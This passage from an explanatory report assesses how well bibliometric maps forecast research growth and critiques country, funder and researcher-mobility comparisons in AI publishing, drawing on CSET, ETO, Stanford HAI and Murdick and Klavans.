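Fewer than 4% of these clusters grew exceptionally, so random picks would have been right less than 4% of the time. The formula was right about 35% of the time. A fairer comparison is with the very simple rule of picking every cluster at its peak, which would have had a CSI of about 17% in the 2013 data. The formula did better, but a good part of its success came from the unsurprising fact that clusters already at their peak are the most likely to keep growing.

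The forecast was more accurate still for the ten highest-scoring computing clusters, eight of which grew exceptionally. The internet of things, tenth on the list, grew fastest, at 54.8% a year. Of the other two, monitoring the power use of appliances grew 4.4% a year, and the energy efficiency of cellular networks shrank 1.0% a year.

These tests were easier than a real forecast in two ways. Klavans and colleagues had fitted the weights to what happened after 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 test reused some of the same outcomes. With four weights and about 162,000 observations, the reuse probably didn't matter much. They also set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew exceptionally, which nobody can know in advance. When they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, the overall CSI never reached 25%.

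### The forecasts in use

Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the formula to CSET's merged corpus and made backcasts for 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, each on nine differently seeded maps. The average CSI was 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters. The CSI for AI clusters ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the algorithm's randomness changed which papers made up those clusters, so an analyst could have got very good or very poor AI forecasts by luck.

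They attributed the lower scores to the data. Klavans and colleagues had used Scopus, a single well-curated database, whereas CSET had joined four databases with fewer usable links between them. With fewer links, the clusters are less distinct and their growth is harder to predict. CSET also changed the formula slightly, replacing the change in reference vitality with a measure of how recently other papers had cited the cluster. It gave the new measure the old weight of 0.1 and did not refit the other weights.

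In later work for CSET, Boyack and Klavans (2022) published 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and recorded whether each cluster grew exceptionally over the three and four years from 2016 (*Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*). According to Murdick and Klavans, this line of work met the FUSE standard in most fields, and the largest gains also came from better clusters rather than better indicators.

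Two groups used the formula to make real forecasts. Klavans and colleagues published a list of AI clusters they expected to grow exceptionally from 2018 to 2021 and said they looked forward to scoring it. Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast exceptional growth for 161 of 600 AI clusters between May 2020 and May 2023. Neither group appears to have published a score for its list.

ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the old four-indicator model proved over time to have a precision of only about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten of the clusters it flagged did not go on to grow exceptionally. In the historical data for ETO's new model, somewhat under 9% of all clusters grew exceptionally. If the rate was similar while the old model was in use, its flags were hardly better than random picks.

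One possible reason is that CSET flagged too many clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues selected the top 2,000, but CSET elsewhere forecast extreme growth for 4,187, and a longer list has to include weaker candidates. The pandemic also disrupted publishing during these years.

ETO has replaced the formula with a neural network that uses 141 features, including publication trends, the number of preprints and collaboration between countries. ETO reports large gains in predictive power, but the network is harder to explain than the formula. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, using the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022, for both. The test therefore measures how well the network works on unfamiliar clusters, but not how well it forecasts growth in later years.

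### What happened to generative adversarial networks

A cluster of 964 papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs) ranked first on the 2018 list. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, in which one produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. GANs also ranked first among the computer vision clusters in the 2020 forecast. Most people in AI would probably have considered this a good prediction.

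Growth forecasts are hard to score because clusters can split. Murdick and Klavans report that a 2018 community on GANs for image editing had broken up by 2021 into communities working on filling in missing parts of videos, biometric security, video compression, and editing images through a network's internal representation of them. They used a different database and clustering method from the 2020 paper, so this wasn't exactly the cluster on the list, but the difficulty is the same. If an analyst keeps the 2018 cluster and adds later papers to it, the forecast may well come true. If the analyst makes a new map instead, it shows four smaller clusters, perhaps none as large as the original. Whether the forecast was right then depends on how the analyst matches the old cluster to the new ones.

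A policymaker would also want to know about the split, because biometric security and video compression matter to different agencies. Neither agency would learn much from a forecast that "GANs" will grow.

### The 2026 approach

Murdick and Klavans treat this kind of reorganization as normal at the frontier of research and as a useful sign of where new problems are forming. They built a new map from the papers of each of three periods, 2014–2018, 2017–2021 and 2020–2024. Each map has roughly 100,000 clusters of at least 25 papers. They call the maps independent, although consecutive maps share two years of papers.

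They also replaced direct citation with bibliographic coupling, which links papers that cite much of the same earlier work. In 2020 Klavans and colleagues had ruled this method out for complete databases because it produces hundreds of billions of links. But it can link a new paper to others on the day it appears, before anyone has cited it. The latest map, for example, has a cluster on using large general-purpose AI models to outline organs and tumors in medical images. Nearly all of its papers are from 2023 or 2024, so most would have been too new to help form a cluster in CSET's December 2025 rebuild.

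Finally, they switched from predicting exceptional growth to predicting citations per paper. Their model uses 28 features, such as the number of authors leaving a cluster and the flow of citations between it and other clusters, with separate equations for different fields. Predicting citations avoids the 8% cutoff, under which a cluster growing 7.9% counts as a failure. It also makes the GAN problem less serious, since papers can keep collecting citations after their cluster splits.

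The model's R², the share of the variation between clusters that it accounts for, was 0.67 on the 2018 map and 0.73 on the 2021 map. When Murdick and Klavans applied the 2021 equations to the 2018 clusters, R² was 0.60. This last figure is a better measure of how the model does on data it wasn't fitted to, and it means the typical error is about 37% smaller than from guessing the average for every cluster. But this test ran backward in time, and they reported no forward test for citations per paper. They did report one for total citations, in which the 2018 equations kept at least 97% of their explanatory power on the 2021 map.

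Murdick and Klavans consider the model good enough to separate likely high-impact areas from low-impact ones, but not precise enough to predict individual breakthroughs. It also predicts citation impact rather than growth, which was FUSE's focus, and a cluster can be highly cited while it shrinks. An official who wants to know which areas will grow still has to rely on ETO's neural network, whose forecasts, based on July 2026 data, extend to the end of 2028.

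## What author records show about countries, funders and researchers' moves

Policymakers who find an interesting cluster usually want to know next which countries work on it and who pays for the research. They can find partial answers in the papers, because authors usually list their employers and often thank their funders.

### One paper, two countries

CSET uses whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every country named in its authors' affiliations. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a paper with authors in the United States and Japan, which adds one paper to each country's total. Adding a second author in Japan would not change either total. The main alternative, fractional counting, divides one credit among the countries. If two of the three authors work in Japan, Japan gets two-thirds of a paper and the United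 States one-third.

Whole counting shows how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting estimates how much of the world's output it produced. Whole counting favors small countries with many foreign partners, since a paper with one Swiss author among twenty counts as a full paper for Switzerland. Under either method, a Chinese citizen's work at Stanford counts toward the American total.

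Adding whole counts together counts papers with authors in more than one country more than once. Rahkovsky and colleagues added up the papers from China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, got 54 million, and took the remaining 10.3 million papers with a known country to be from elsewhere. But the 54 million includes every US-Chinese paper twice, so the number from elsewhere must be higher. The world totals in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) appear to be sums of CSET's country figures, in which case they also count some papers more than once.

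Missing country data is a bigger problem. Of the 104.9 million clustered papers in 2021, 40.6 million had no country, which Rahkovsky and colleagues attributed to software that could not fully interpret the affiliations. Among papers with both references and citations, the gap was much smaller, at 10 million of 54.7 million. These gaps can distort each country's share because they affect some countries more than others. About 97% of the Japanese-language articles had no country. For Chinese-language articles from CNKI, the team assumed that the authors worked in China.

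### AI output by country

AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The Research Almanac's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, include more than 130,000 English-language papers about large language models, a subject that grew 886% over the period.

The table uses ETO's country figures. The last column shows the share of each country's AI papers that are in the most-cited tenth of AI research.

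| Country | AI papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of world | Citations per paper | Share of its papers in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 119% | 25% | 22.3 | 13% |
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 14% | 33.9 | 16% |
| India | 186,797 | 212% | 10% | 11.4 | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 48% | 4% | 34.2 | 18% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 43% | 4% | 27.1 | 13% |
| South Korea | 47,772 | 87% | 3% | 24.6 | 14% |

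China published about 1.8 times as many papers as the United States, but the average American paper had about 50% more citations. Most of the countries compared have more than a tenth of their papers in the top tenth by citations, partly because whole counting credits a highly cited international paper to each country involved.

The ranking also changes with the subject. In AI for medicine, the American share was 21% and the Chinese share 15%. In autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, China led by 19% to 18%, and its output had grown 268% since 2019, against 28% for the United States.

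The best-known rival count is in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Its 2022 to 2024 editions used CSET's publication figures. Since 2025, it has used OpenAlex and a classifier built around a list of computer science topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013.

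Stanford HAI puts China's share for 2024 at 17.8% and the American share at 7.3%. China appears to do worse here than in ETO's figures because 39.3% of the papers have no known country. Without those papers, China's share is about 29% and the American share 12%. That gap is wider than ETO's, partly because ETO's figures cover six years and China's output was growing faster. The American share also fell by three percentage points in 2024, the year the unknown share jumped. Stanford HAI thinks changes in the database probably caused the jump, so part of the American decline may also come from those changes.

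### Which funders back growing fields

Rahkovsky and colleagues also compared six public funders across the 600 AI clusters in their growth forecast, including the 161 they had flagged as fast-growing. They searched acknowledgments for each funder's name, acronym and sub-offices, and for misspellings of "European Commission".

Only 18 million of the 104.9 million clustered papers named any funder. Some of the rest may also have been funded, since authors forget to acknowledge grants and databases fail to record acknowledgments. A funder whose grantees acknowledge grants more carefully will therefore look more generous than others. Because of this, the team considered it impossible to compare funders' totals directly and instead compared each funder with itself.

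The study counted a funder as a contributor to a cluster if the share of the cluster's papers that credited the funder was above that funder's own median. For the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the median was 1.7%, so it counted as a contributor wherever it had supported more than that share of the papers. If a funder chose work without regard to growth, about 27% of the clusters it contributed to would be fast-growing, because 161 of the 600 clusters were.

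The last column of the table shows the share of each funder's papers, rather than its clusters, that were in fast-growing areas. It is calculated from the same study's counts.

| Funder | AI-cluster papers crediting it | Fast-growing share of its clusters | Fast-growing share of its papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China (NNSFC) | 256,526 | 30.7% | 39.9% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 22,984 | 35.0% | 40.6% |
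| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 18,821 | 30.0% | 43.7% |
| European Commission | 18,731 | 21.9% | 25.1% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| European Research Council (ERC) | 7,037 | 36.2% | 42.6% |
| *All AI clusters* | | *26.8%* | *33.3%* |

The study's main finding about growth was that the ERC and NSF stand out when funders are compared by clusters. NIH comes first when they are compared by papers, with NNSFC almost level with NSF. The European Commission is last on both measures. Rahkovsky and colleagues described most of the funders as only slightly above chance. "Fast-growing" clusters were those forecast to grow by a formula that mainly favored young clusters and later proved unreliable. It is therefore safer to say that NSF and the ERC favored young subjects than that they picked subjects that would grow.

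The study calls NNSFC the largest funder of AI research, despite warning about totals. NNSFC probably does support the most papers, because it has 11 times as many as NSF and missing acknowledgments are unlikely to explain so large a gap. But it may not spend the most money, since a paper counts the same whatever the size of the grant. About 70% of Chinese papers in these clusters credited NNSFC, while 12% of American ones credited NSF. China may rely more on one funder, or its researchers may be more diligent about naming it.

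Research topics also differed by country. Chinese authors wrote 56% of the papers in a cluster on choosing between options with several attributes, while American authors wrote 3%. In a cluster on bias and fairness, American authors wrote 48% and Chinese authors wrote 1%.

### Specialization: language models and batteries

Murdick and Klavans measure such differences with an observed-to-expected ratio. They multiply the number of papers in a cluster by a country's share of the world's research that year, then compare the result with the number of papers the country published in that cluster.

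Murdick and Klavans call a country "above expected" in a cluster of papers only if its count is in the top 5% of what chance would produce. Suppose a country produces 15% of the world's research. In a cluster of 1,000 papers, it would be expected to have 150. If it has 200, the ratio of actual to expected papers is 1.33, and chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the country qualifies. In a cluster of 25 papers, the expected number is 3.75, and five papers give the same ratio. But chance would produce five or more about a third of the time, so the country doesn't qualify.

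The ratio measures a country's emphasis on a cluster, not the size of its output. A country with 1% of world research and 3% of a cluster's papers has a ratio of 3, while a country with 25% of both has a ratio of 1, even though it published about eight times as many of the cluster's papers.

The 2018 map had nine clusters on large language models, and the 2024 map had 92. Those 92 clusters contained 30,220 papers, of which 5,537 had American authors, 2,819 had Chinese authors and 2,374 had authors from the EU. The United States led by more than ten percentage points in 51 of the clusters. China publishes more AI papers overall, but the United States publishes about twice as many as China in these clusters.

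This lead is less secure than it looks. The clusters include one on how well chatbots do on medical licensing exams, which has little to do with building better models. The three totals add up to 10,730, so at least 19,490 papers came from other countries or had no recorded country. If Chinese affiliations are missing more often than American ones, the true gap is smaller.

The pattern is reversed in lithium-ion battery research. On the 2018 map, China had 22,944 papers and the United States 5,186, a ratio of 4.4 to 1, and by 2024 the ratio was 4.6 to 1. China published more than expected in the main battery chemistries, such as silicon anodes and nickel-rich cathodes. In 2018, the United States published more than expected in 13 clusters, all about measuring materials, modeling them or engineering devices rather than making materials in bulk.

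An American program officer could use this to ask whether the agency chose to stay out of core battery chemistry or just hasn't received good proposals. Murdick and Klavans don't say which answer would be right, and a country may reasonably leave a crowded field to others.

### Portfolio agility

The second measure, portfolio agility, tracks how fast a country shifts its research. Murdick and Klavans take the 10,000 clusters with the highest predicted citations per paper, calculate how fast the country's output in them grew between two three-year periods, and subtract the growth in its total output. If a country's output grew 17.0% a year in those clusters and 3.2% overall, its score is 13.8 percentage points.

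They do the same for the 10,000 clusters with the lowest predicted citations. Here a more negative score ranks higher because it means the country is withdrawing faster. These are the scores for five of the ten systems they compared, with ranks in parentheses.

| System | Top clusters, 2018 | Top clusters, 2021 | Top clusters, 2024 | Bottom clusters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.7 (2) | 24.7 (1) | 20.7 (1) | −7.2 (1) |
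| China | 18.2 (1) | 18.5 (6) | 16.9 (4) | −6.8 (2) |
| European Union | 11.9 (7) | 19.5 (5) | 16.0 (7) | −3.5 (8) |
| United States | 10.8 (9) | 17.0 (8) | 13.9 (8) | −3.6 (7) |
| Japan | 9.3 (10) | 14.2 (10) | 12.8 (9) | −2.6 (10) |

Murdick and Klavans conclude that India and China are at or near the top and that the United States and the EU are persistently in the bottom third. The first claim holds for India, but China fell to sixth in 2021, although it would have been second if the clusters had been chosen by the citations they actually received. The claim about the EU is too strong, because it was fifth in 2021 and seventh out of ten is not in the bottom third. In 2024 the EU was only 1.3 points behind second-placed South Korea.

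All ten systems were moving toward the top clusters, partly because of how Murdick and Klavans chose those clusters. The model that predicts citations uses recent growth in publications, so growing clusters are more likely to make the list. China publishes enough to affect which clusters make it, averaging 36.4 papers per top cluster, compared with 24.5 for the United States and 7.8 for India.

A low rank may also be deliberate, since governments pay for research on public health, security and industrial problems that other scientists seldom cite. Murdick and Klavans warn against using the scoreboard to allocate money mechanically, and say it can't show whether a broad portfolio results from choice or institutional inertia.

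### Following a researcher from paper to paper

Affiliations can also show when researchers move. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives the example of a professor who leaves Georgetown for Oxford. Her earlier papers list Georgetown and her later ones Oxford, so an analyst who puts them in order can see roughly when she moved.

*Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) scores physicists' moves between countries using the affiliations they list. Each year, a physicist gets one point for every country that was not among the previous year's affiliations. Someone who lists the United States in 2020, the United States and Britain in 2021, Britain in 2022 and the United States in 2023 gets two points, one for Britain and one for the return. But a visiting post at a British university could produce the same record without the physicist ever moving house.

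Matching names to people causes worse mistakes. If the software treats two researchers called Wei Zhang, one in Beijing and one in Boston, as the same person, it will record repeated moves between China and the United States that never happened. If it treats "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" as different people, it may miss a real move. In CSET's merged corpus, 21% of articles have no author data. OpenAlex sometimes fills in a missing affiliation from the author's most recent papers, which could place a researcher who has just moved in the wrong country.

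CSET's best-known work on whether foreign PhD graduates stay in the United States avoids these problems by using surveys. In 2022 Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot used a federal survey of people with doctorates to find that about 77% of the international students who earned science and engineering PhDs at American universities between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. Publication records would miss graduates who joined companies and stopped publishing. CSET has also surveyed AI PhD graduates about their career and immigration plans, which publication records don't include.

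More recent figures suggest that the United States is attracting fewer people. Stanford HAI used data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI specialists from their research, datasets and models. The net flow into the United States, arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a 12-month rolling average. The report's summary describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of people moving to the country, but net flow can also fall because more people leave. Zeki's data exclude talent in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the United States and China, which concerns Washington most.

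### Does the country that publishes most lead in AI?

Inferring "China leads in AI" from "China publishes the most AI papers" requires assuming that the important work is published, that databases include it, that software assigns it to the right country, and that paper or citation counts reflect the value of the research.

The assumption about publishing is the weakest. Stanford HAI, using a list by the research group Epoch AI, counted 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them and universities produced one. The developers of 80 of the models did not release the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them.

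OpenAI released 19 of those models, more than anyone else, but it isn't among the ten companies with the most AI papers in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is on the list and published more than Meta or Nvidia. Its higher paper count doesn't mean it is ahead of OpenAI in AI.

Companies also seem to be writing fewer of the most influential papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, Stanford HAI attributed 19 to industry in 2022 and six in 2024. These figures overstate the decline because HAI counts papers that companies wrote with universities separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024.

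CSET has lost access to many Chinese journals, and the missing records would tend to understate China's lead in the number of papers. Errors in assigning countries could make the figures too high or too low. Neither problem is likely to reverse that lead, which appears in every count here that covers AI as a whole.

China's lead over the United States shrinks, then reverses, as the measure becomes more selective. In ETO's data, China has 1.8 times as many AI papers as the United States, but only 1.4 times as many in the most-cited tenth. In Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024, the United States leads by 46 to 41, down from 64 to 33 in 2021. It also leads in notable models for 2025, by 50 to 30. These figures come from different datasets and years, so the ratios shouldn't be compared too closely.

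Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, because researchers can inflate them by citing themselves or agreeing to cite one another. Murdick and Klavans note that China's system for evaluating research strongly rewards citations, which has measurably affected national rankings. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

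They still defend citations as a proxy for discovery, because citations leave a trace of how methods and results spread from one group of researchers to another. They offer four reasons why their own measures are less vulnerable than a simple count:

- They study whole clusters, so one author's odd habits matter less.
- Their model draws on much more than citation counts.
- They compare the top and bottom 10,000 clusters and ignore small differences in the middle.
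- They compare each country with its own baseline, which removes lasting national differences in citation habits.

These are good protections against individual cheating and random noise, but weaker against an incentive that affects a whole country. If Chinese researchers crowd into subjects where citations are easy to get, China will look agile on this measure, and subtracting its overall growth won't correct for that. Murdick and Klavans also argue that patterns repeated across all three maps are unlikely to be artifacts of citation, but an incentive that lasts for years would produce a repeated pattern too.

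They accept that the size of China's advantage is uncertain and recommend checking it against patent licensing, networks of personal contacts and the movement of trained workers.
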